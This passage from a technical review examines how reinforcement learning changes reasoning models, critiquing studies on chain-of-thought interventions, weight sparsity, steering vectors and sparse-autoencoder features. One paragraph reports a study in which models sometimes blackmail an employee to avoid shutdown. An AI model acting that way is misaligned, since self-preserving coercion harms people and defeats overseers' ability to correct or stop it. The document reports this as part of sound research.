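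Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) account for such redundancy in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* by testing every step twice. They alter the numbers in a step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose altering a checking step lowers this probability from 95 to 94 percent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 70 to 20 percent when they are altered. The effects are 0.01 and 0.50, so the step scores about 0.26, compared with 0.01 if it were tested only with the earlier steps intact.

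Even so, many steps scored close to zero. On MATH problems, about 35 percent of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's traces largely preserved its accuracy.

These scores depend on making the model answer immediately after the step, so they miss any effect that comes through later steps. For example, "Let me set up an equation instead" contains no result, and the model may be no closer to answering right after writing it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had models regenerate the rest of the trace from each sentence onwards, and found that sentences about planning or uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that performed calculations.

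### Text the model wouldn't have written

An unchanged answer can also mean that the model detected the altered step. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that reasoning models usually recover from altered traces and that expressing doubt helps them recover. A model that corrects an altered step has used that step, but it gives the same answer as if it had ignored it.

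These cases are hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that still reached the right answer. The share it classed as silently ignoring the change ranged from 4 to 89 percent, depending on the model's instructions.

An inserted sentence may also have little effect on a model that would never have written it at that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where models sometimes blackmail an employee to avoid shutdown. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When they instead sampled continuations from the model itself and chose one with the intended meaning, the effect was much larger, and some of these insertions stopped the blackmail completely.

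Deleting a step has a similar problem, because the model may make the same point again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore sample repeatedly until they have continuations that never repeat the point. A researcher could use this method to test whether a check improves accuracy, by restarting the trace many times just before the check and comparing continuations with and without one. But a model may be less likely to check when its working is going well. The continuations without a check would then be right more often for that reason alone, and the comparison would underestimate how much checking helps.

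## Finding where weights and circuits changed

Swapping tokens couldn't show whether training had altered one attention head or made small changes in every layer. To find out, researchers subtract the weights before training from the weights after it, train only a few parameters, or look for attention heads that became more important.

Many of the results identify where something changed without explaining how the change affects what the model writes. Two further questions are whether the changed part is related to a particular step, such as checking, and whether a second training run would have changed the same part.

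### Most stored weights stay the same

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96 percent hadn't changed. For R1-Zero, the figure was 86 percent, even after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning typically left 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

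The changes were spread across the whole model, with a similar share in nearly every matrix (table of weights) in every layer. Training is therefore unlikely to have altered just one attention head, although many of the changes may not matter.

The researchers then repeated a training run and allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The second model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 for the first, so the other weights could stay fixed without lowering the score. But the weights that changed were still about a fifth of a 7-billion-weight model, which is well over a billion weights. The pattern isn't specific to reinforcement learning, because 91 percent of a Qwen model's weights also stayed the same when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. They conclude that weights change little when a model trains on text it would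 probably have written anyway.

### What rounding hides

Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by around 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 updates in the same direction.

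Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each training step, yet about 99 percent of the 16-bit weight values stayed the same. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up over many steps.

The share of unchanged weights also depends on the cutoff for counting a weight as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences below 0.00001, which misses real changes in very small weights. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same cutoff and found 77 percent of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B, a public RL model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the cutoff to the size of each weight and found 54 percent unchanged in the same model.

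When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But they think rounding is only part of the explanation, because a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction would eventually cross the threshold. In their view, the structure of the pre-trained model steers the larger updates towards certain regions, and rounding hides the smaller updates elsewhere.

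So a weight described as "unchanged" has often changed by an amount too small to store. The finding is some evidence of how training moves weights, but not of how the model performs checking or any other reasoning step.

### Comparing separate training runs

Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5 percent also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. These runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so they are only indirect evidence about training with verifiable rewards.

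Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same starting model, but with different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they took one group of weights in a middle layer and divided the number that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. The average was 0.58, against 0.43 by chance. The overlap disappeared when they rearranged the model's matrices without changing its outputs. The shared positions therefore seem to depend on how the model lays out its computation, and they don't identify a reasoning skill.

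Two runs can also change the same weight in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes in pairs of RL models were nearly orthogonal in every layer. Merging two RL models lowered accuracy on grade-school problems, while merging two fine-tuned models raised it. Wu and colleagues infer that separate runs strengthen different circuits for the same task.

The right angles are weak evidence for this. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so a large amount of noise could hide a small shared change that produced most of the effect. The failed merges are stronger evidence, but the paired models came from different developers, so they differed in more than the random seed.

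### One direction per matrix

A matrix turns one row of numbers into another. The change in a matrix, $\Delta W$, is a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and adds a fixed pattern, $u_i$, to the output, with $\sigma_i$ giving the piece's strength. A change with only one piece has rank 1. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, describing one piece takes about 8,000 numbers, compared with 16 million for the full matrix.

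Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest component of the change RL made to each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. The resulting models were on average 99.17 percent as accurate as the RL models. Models trained by fine-tuning or distillation needed more components.

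This percentage is a ratio of accuracies, which can be much higher than the share of the RL gain recovered. If a base model scores 76 percent and its RL version scores 80, a rank-1 model with a ratio of 99.17 percent scores 79.3, which recovers 83 percent of the gain. The base model itself would have a ratio of 95 percent.

This result is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the changes had nearly the highest rank possible. Rank is the number of pieces in a change, however weak each one is, so a change can have thousands of pieces even if most of its effect comes from one.

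Several pieces besides the strongest also raised accuracy when Cai and colleagues added them alone. The strongest pieces changed in a nearly straight line during training, so they could predict the later changes from early ones. This made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 percent of the final performance. The prediction doesn't require knowing which input patterns the pieces respond to, or whether they affect checking, the opening word or something else. Repeating the training and comparing the strongest pieces would show whether their direction is a stable result of the reward.

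### Training 13 numbers

Researchers can also limit what training changes, rather than simplify the change afterwards. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained as few as 13 numbers with GRPO. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random change built from a matrix's strongest directions. Many matrices share the same number, so the 13 numbers alter weights throughout the model.

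| Numbers trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters recovered 66 percent of the average gain, and training 196 recovered 87 percent. The paper's best-known result is a rise from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. But its benchmark comparison uses another group's score of 88.2 percent for the untrained model, which would leave a gain of only about 4 points.

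Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to encode a new method of doing algebra. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. This is a reasonable inference for Qwen, but Llama models improved less with so few numbers. All the runs rewarded correct answers, so they don't show how much of Qwen's gain random rewards would have produced.

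### From a location to an explanation

A steering vector is a fixed row of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer with reinforcement learning and left the original weights alone. These are the results of training and testing on MATH problems:

| Model | Before training | Only vectors trained | All weights trained |
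|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

An answer counted as correct only if it was in a box. Two of the models scored near zero, probably because they rarely used the box, so part of their gain may come from learning the format.

The researchers interpreted each vector by finding the words whose directions in the model were most similar to it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 17 was close to "correctness" and "confirmation", and they suggest that the model verifies its steps there. The evidence is thin because later layers can transform the vector's effect, as the researchers acknowledge, and because the vector at layer 2 was close to names such as "Antonio" and "Switzerland". A better test would remove the layer 17 vector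 and count how often the model checks its steps.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer can transform this vector, so it acts directly on the token scores. Its largest effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Without the vector, adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

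This result explains the change as well as locating it. The team identified what the vector does, predicted that one word would have much the same effect, and confirmed this without altering the model's internals. The change affects the opening of the answer, which fits the earlier experiments with "Alright" and "Okay". Training on a different set of problems produced a vector that again favoured "To". In Llama, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

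The vector at the second-to-last layer promotes "To" and can also replace "solution" with "calculations", which may keep the model from finishing too early. It kept more than half of its gain in a test where it bypassed the attention heads in the final layer.

These findings explain the trained vectors, but ordinary training may achieve the same gain in a different way. A fully trained model could learn to begin with "To" through small changes in every layer.

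### Attribution patching

To find which connections between components matter, a researcher could remove each one and see how much worse the model predicts a text. This takes a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on a text and calculate its loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual tokens less probability.
2. Record the output, $O$, that each component sends to later ones.
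3. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient, $g$, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in a later component's input.
4. Estimate the effect of removing the connection as $-g \cdot O$.

Suppose a component sends the numbers $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.1, 0.3)$. Then $g \cdot O = 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so removing the connection should raise the loss by about 0.1, which means the connection was helping. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate until the connection is completely removed, which is often wrong for large changes.

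Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used this method on four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each. Activation intensity is the average size of the estimated effects, ignoring their signs. It usually rose after GRPO or PPO, a related algorithm. In the two pairs they could measure on half-length MATH solutions, it rose by 7 and 13 percent. The effects also varied more across connections and from one problem to the next. DPO didn't consistently raise intensity or variety.

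The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model use pathways it had underused. But they analysed only problems that both models solved, which excludes those the model could solve only after training. Each model also processed its own solutions, so differences in the text could account for some of the change. The contrast with DPO is uncertain too, because they tested DPO in one pair of models and the other algorithms in different ones. An average over every connection doesn't identify which of them matter for checking. The result recurs across several model families, but a second training run might not strengthen the same connections.

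### Attention heads that appear during training

Circuit analysis looks for a small set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the model. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) scored connections by comparing the model's activity on a normal prompt and a corrupted one. They averaged the gradient at several points between the two, so the estimate depends less on assuming that the model's response changes linearly. They kept the connections with the highest scores and checked that the model could still do the task when they removed the others.

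An "emergent" attention head belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's. The original circuit in a small Qwen mathematics model had 56 heads. GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems, while supervised fine-tuning added 34. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of emergent heads rose and fell with the reward.

Training doesn't add heads to the model. A head counts as emergent even if it ranks just below the cutoff before training and just above it afterwards. The prompts also differed, with openings like "To determine" for ordinary models and "Okay, so I have this problem" for reasoning models, so some heads may have entered a circuit because the text had changed.

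Park and colleagues switched off between five and ten heads at a time in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5 billion weights | Emergent | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights | From a trivia circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion weights | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
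| 7 billion weights | Emergent | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| 7 billion weights | From a trivia circuit | 50.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

The smaller model got worse without its emergent heads, though its drop on AIME 2024, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, amounts to a single problem. The larger model improved on both AIME tests when its emergent heads were removed. Removing heads found with trivia questions ruined the smaller model's performance, presumably because it needs them for nearly everything. *CircuitLens* (2026) addresses this by measuring how much each head matters for Olympiad-style problems and for one-step arithmetic, then looking for heads that matter specifically for the harder problems. *CircuitLens* still doesn't claim to have found a causal pathway.

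We also learn little about reinforcement learning from these removals, because distilled models learn by fine-tuning. Park and colleagues tested the heads that emerged under GRPO by changing the strength of those heads in the original model. Multiplying one set of heads by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH from 56 to 60 percent, but halving the same heads raised it to 63 percent. AIME accuracy fell both times. If strengthening the heads improved reasoning, weakening them should have lowered MATH accuracy. The heads evidently influence the answers, but the experiment doesn't show what they do or link any of them to a step such as checking.

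At least two heads emerged in both GRPO runs, according to the short list of examples for each. Both heads also appear in the list for supervised fine-tuning, so they may have more to do with this model than with reinforcement learning.

Changes in what the heads attend to may be more consistent. In models that reason about images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with several training recipes increased attention from the reasoning text to the image in the middle and late layers. This suggests that the models use the image more while reasoning, though more attention doesn't necessarily mean they use it better.

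### Old machinery and new uses

A small change in the weights could make a model use an existing mechanism more often, or it could connect an existing signal to a behaviour it didn't affect before. Suppose a model has an internal signal, $e$, that is 1 after an arithmetic error and 0 after a correct line. The probability that it writes "Wait" next is

$$P(\text{Wait}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + a \cdot e)}}$$

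where the $e$ with the exponent is the usual mathematical constant, $b$ sets how readily the model writes the word in general, and $a$ sets how strongly the error signal promotes it.

| | $a$ | $b$ | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before training | 1 | −4 | 5% | 2% |
| First model, after training | 1 | −2 | 27% | 12% |
| Second model, before training | 0 | −4 | 2% | 2% |
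| Second model, after training | 3 | −4 | 27% | 2% |

The first model already used the signal to trigger "Wait", and training made it write the word more readily everywhere. In the second, the signal existed but had no influence on "Wait" until training connected them. Training changed one number in each model, and both now write "Wait" after 27 percent of errors. We can tell the models apart by counting how often each writes "Wait" after correct lines, but not by counting changed weights or how often each writes "Wait" after errors.

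*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes what looks like reuse in real models. These models can answer with or without a trace, and they skip it when the prompt contains an empty block where the trace would normally go. In each model, only five to seven heads had at least 10 percent of their attention on this block. Reinforcement learning's effect passed through heads that already attended to the block in the original model.

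For checking, a researcher could tell the two cases apart by raising the error signal in the base model and seeing whether "Wait" becomes more likely. It would in the first case but not the second. In a real model, the researcher would first have to find the signal, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features.

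## Testing internal features by adding and removing them

A single number in a model's internal activity usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers looking for something like an error signal search for features instead. A feature is a direction in this activity that responds to one recognisable kind of content. Researchers can add a feature to the base model to see whether it produces the RL model's behaviour, or remove it from the RL model to see whether the behaviour goes away.

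### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild rows of internal activity from a dictionary of features. For each row $x$, it gives every feature $f$ a strength $z_f$ so that

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $b$ is a fixed offset. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero. An autoencoder for a small Qwen model, for example, might have 12,288 features but use only 32 of them for any one row.

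An autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers infer what each one represents by reading the passages where it is strongest. They can easily get this wrong. A feature that is strongest on "Wait, that's not right" might respond to mistakes, or only to the word "Wait". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests supposed reasoning features by inserting words like "Wait" into ordinary text. It warns that autoencoders can favour simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning.

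If researchers train one autoencoder on the base model and another on the RL model, they can't compare the two feature by feature, because feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by rebuilding both models' activity on the same text from a single set of strengths:

$$x_{\text{base}} \approx b_{\text{base}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f^{\text{base}}, \qquad x_{\text{RL}} \approx b_{\text{RL}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f^{\text{RL}}$$

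A crosscoder gives each feature one direction per model. If a feature's direction has size 1 in the base model and size 3 in the RL model, the RL model's share is $3/(1+3) = 0.75$. A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means almost only the RL model does. Crosscoders can also cover several layers of one model, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces a version that reserves some features for each model in advance, which makes it better at finding features that only one model has.

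### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering adds a feature's direction to a model's activity, and ablation subtracts whatever the feature was contributing:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, d_f, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_f\, d_f$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the feature is added. Steering the base model tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce the RL model's behaviour when everything else stays as it was before training, while ablating the feature in the RL model tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour.

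A feature can pass the adding test and fail the removing test, or the reverse. Suppose a feature makes a model put its answer in a box. Adding it to the base model might be enough to produce boxes, yet the RL model might still produce them by another route when the feature is removed. A feature that holds the digit to carry in a sum could show the opposite result. The RL model can't do the sum without it, but adding it to the base model at a fixed strength would only insert the same digit everywhere.

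Both tests need controls, because a large enough change to a model's activity will disrupt almost anything it does. The usual control is to make a change of the same size in a random direction, or to remove an equal number of unrelated features. The dictionary itself can also affect the result. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model that reinforcement learning had taught to call software tools. The model named a correct tool on 19 percent of test prompts. Replacing its activity with a crosscoder's reconstruction, without strengthening or removing any feature, raised the figure to 50.1 percent on average across 48 crosscoders.

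The same study's best-known result is that strengthening a single feature raised correct tool use by 65 percentage points. But the test used only 40 prompts, and it was run on the RL model, so it doesn't show that the feature is sufficient for correct tool use in the base model. The study also didn't compare the feature with random directions. The feature responds to the markup around a tool call, so strengthening it may have helped mainly by getting the model to start writing one.

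### Steering towards the right format

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, ran both tests using a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They trained one autoencoder on activity from a model before reinforcement learning and from versions saved during it, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems for 600 steps. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and was placed inside a box or answer tags.

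Most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, while the ones that grew weaker responded to things like the objects and units in the problem.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model and scored its solutions in two ways. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers in the rewarded format, while lenient accuracy counts correct answers in any format.

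| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the rewarded format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, steered with $\alpha = 5$ | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Before RL, steered with $\alpha = 10$ | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Before RL, steered with $\alpha = 15$ | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Before RL, steered with $\alpha = 20$ | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

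At the best steering strength, the steered model slightly outperformed the RL model. Steering along random directions didn't produce the same peak. But the original model already reached the correct answer 27.5 percent of the time, though it rarely put it in the right format. In one problem about DVDs, it worked out the correct answer, 7, but left out the tags, while the RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

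The published confidence intervals fit a test of 120 problems. If that was the test's size, reinforcement learning added 15 correct answers under the strict rule but only 4 under the lenient one, and a gain of 4 could easily be chance. So most of the early gain was in format, and the strengthened features are enough to produce it. The researchers added these features at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where little computation remains before the model outputs a token. The effect may therefore be much like that of Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector, which made a model begin its answers with "To".

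### The figure of 80 percent

The steering results don't match the abstract's claim that steering recovers around 80 percent of the performance gain from reinforcement learning. Steering raised strict accuracy by 14.2 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 12.5, so steering recovered about 114 percent of the gain. The rate for answers in the rewarded format is about 115 percent. For lenient accuracy, the comparison is between 7 extra problems and 4, too few to give a meaningful rate.

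The closest match to the 80 percent figure in the appendix is 78 percent, the share of a training gain that came from format. When the researchers trained a model on GSM8K, strict accuracy on that benchmark rose by 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5, and they differ by the 18 points due to format. If this is the source of the figure, it does not measure the share of the gain that steering recovered. Either way, the figure doesn't show how much of the improved reasoning a few features can reproduce.

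### Gains that steering did not reproduce

Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the original model on this test, and 98.3 percent of answers were in the rewarded format. Reasoning probably improved as well as formatting, although the percentages again fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain in accuracy only 13 problems.

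About 86 percent of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in features related to format, while reasoning improved more slowly. The steering experiment used the short run, so it can't show whether adding features would reproduce the later gain in reasoning.

The researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and tested whether the original model could already solve them. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. But its single attempts succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average, so these problems were not very hard for it, and the result may not apply to harder ones.

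Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent without reinforcement learning, compared with 76.0 percent after it. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, well short of the 61.4 percent reached with reinforcement learning. A steering experiment on GSM8K alone could therefore recover nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning by having the same effect as a few examples in the prompt.

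### An arithmetic feature set

Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the reasoning itself. They selected a small set that was strong in the original model's rare correct solutions, responded more to difficult mathematics than to trivial prompts, grew stronger on four benchmarks, and dominated the later part of the model's solutions.

Ablating this set of arithmetic features in the RL model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent and on MATH-500 from 20.8 to 11.7 percent. Removing a set of format features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Scores on general knowledge and logic questions barely changed. Without the arithmetic set, the model still wrote solutions that looked orderly, but the numbers were wrong. The size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30 to 37 points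 in other runs in the same appendix.

Adding the set to the original model didn't work nearly as well. The best method, which held the features at a chosen strength, raised accuracy by 6 points, compared with about 34 points from reinforcement learning. The features stay active while the RL model writes a solution, but in the original model they gradually fade. The researchers suggest that the set reflects a computation the model has to keep going, which a fixed addition can't replace. This is plausible because arithmetic needs different values at different moments.

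The dictionary leaves about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, so the set may be missing parts that the computation needs. It is also unclear how much of the set's role comes from training. If ablating the set harmed the original model just as badly, the simpler explanation would be that both models depend on the same arithmetic machinery. The ablation results come from the 1.5-billion-weight model, and similar tests on models with 3 and 7 billion weights were inconclusive.

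### A test set that favours the hypothesis

Reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes improves a model's answers in other subjects. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for features that could explain this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 47,000 mathematics problems, and fine-tuned other copies on a larger model's solutions to the same problems. Using crosscoders, they found many features almost exclusive to the fine-tuned models, but few almost exclusive to the RL models.

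The researchers then took five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and common sense, and kept only the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were stronger in the RL model at the last token of these questions, and kept those that stood out in all five sets. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-weight model and 16 for the 7-billion-weight one.

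The next step was to set these features to zero in the RL models and to a high fixed value in the base models. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HeadQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroed in the 4B RL model | −46.2 | −43.9 | −21.2 | −14.0 | −33.3 |
| Zeroed in the 7B RL model | −21.9 | −24.4 | −23.8 | −44.4 | −20.0 |
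| Amplified in the 4B base model | +36.3 | +36.0 | +21.2 | +38.0 | +33.3 |
| Amplified in the 7B base model | +12.5 | +24.4 | +14.3 | +55.6 | +40.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of features controls how well the models generalise. But they measured these changes on questions they had selected, where the base model starts at 0 percent and the RL model at 100 percent. Any disturbance can therefore only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's.

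Suppose random noise changes a fifth of a model's answers to two-option questions. On the selected questions, the base model's accuracy would rise from 0 to 20 percent, and the RL model's would fall from 100 to 80 percent. The noise would seem to carry the ability to generalise. On the full benchmark, a model that normally scores 80 percent would fall to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ percent.

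The features had similar effects on two benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose them. Zeroing the features lowered the RL models' scores by 12 to 25 points, and amplifying them raised the base models' scores by 23 to 33. However, the researchers selected the questions in the same way. One of the two benchmarks, PIQA, has only two options per question, so any change to the base model's wrong answer makes it correct.

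Choosing questions this way can also make ordinary disagreement between models look like generalisation. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 77.6 to 76.1 percent, yet the RL model still answered some questions correctly that the base model had missed, as any two models with similar scores would. Qwen3-4B-Base did improve overall on this benchmark, from 20.1 to 50.5 percent. But guessing among five options would score 20 percent, so the base model may have been failing at the format of the questions rather than at common sense.

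Random noise probably doesn't explain all the corrections. Amplifying the features in the 7B base model corrected 55.6 percent of the selected wrong answers on SciQ, while switching each one to a random choice among the other three options would correct about 33 percent. But a model's second choice is right more often than a random one, so this comparison can't replace a control. Shi and colleagues report no test with random features, no scores for the modified models on the full benchmarks, and no count of the selected questions. A convincing test would zero and amplify equally active random features, and check that amplifying the chosen features raises accuracy over all the questions, including those the base model already got right.

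### Letting the RL model choose when to steer

A fixed addition can't adapt to each step of a problem, as solving it seems to require. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, therefore built a hybrid that steers the base model differently at different points. They first trained an autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on a reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence. Its features corresponded to kinds of step, such as breaking down a problem, performing a calculation or declaring an answer. Autoencoders this small are fairly stable. In one model, 93 percent of their features matched across different random seeds, compared with about 30 percent for large ones.

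For each kind of step, the researchers trained a vector to add to the base model. The hybrid then works as follows:

1. The base model and the reasoning model both process the text so far.
2. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activity to decide which kind of step should come next.
4. The program adds the vector for that step to the base model's activity, and the base model chooses the token.

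The RL model influences the text only by choosing the position and the vector. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' token swaps, it never supplies a token that the base model wouldn't choose. A small extra network sets how strongly the vector is applied.

The four RL models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which trains Qwen2.5 base models directly with reinforcement learning. These are the results on MATH-500, with the recovery rate on GSM8K for comparison:

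| Weights | Base model | Hybrid | RL model | Recovery on MATH-500 | Recovery on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% |
| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |

With a third benchmark included, the average recovery rate was about 76 percent, and the hybrid steered roughly 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The abstract of an earlier version by Venhoff and colleagues gave the best case, "up to 91%". In the newer version, the average for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 works out at about 8 percent. The paper's figure of 11 percent matches the average when QwQ-32B, which had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is included.

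The controls are much stronger than those in Shi and colleagues' study. With random vectors of the same size, the 1.5- and 32-billion-weight hybrids did worse than their base models. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. Steering at random positions removed the whole gain in the smaller model and left 28 percent in the larger one.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. Their conclusion about reinforcement learning fits the evidence that base models can solve many of the same problems given more attempts. But much of the reasoning may lie in choosing when to use these steps. As with the token swaps, the RL model decides where the base model needs help and what kind.

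The vectors may also carry some of what training taught, not just trigger abilities that the base model already had, because the researchers trained them to make the base model predict the RL model's next tokens. The RL models were also asked to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, while the base models got only the question after a short instruction to answer it. Part of the gap between the models may therefore come from the prompts, and steering could make up for that. In the smallest model, around 30 percent of the steering served to declare an answer.

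A useful extra control would be a single vector that is always on. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors don't vary with the text, yet they recovered much of the gain from full training. If one constant vector did as well as the hybrid on the same models and prompts, the timing would matter less than it seems. The hybrid experiment also didn't remove anything from the RL models, so it tests only sufficiency.

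The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Distillation may have created new kinds of step, or this way of training vectors may just work poorly for those models, as the researchers acknowledge.

### From features to a mechanism

Finding a feature that is both sufficient and necessary for "Wait" explains only part of the mechanism. A full explanation would also include what activates the feature, how the feature leads to the word, how the word affects the answer, and which of these connections training changed.

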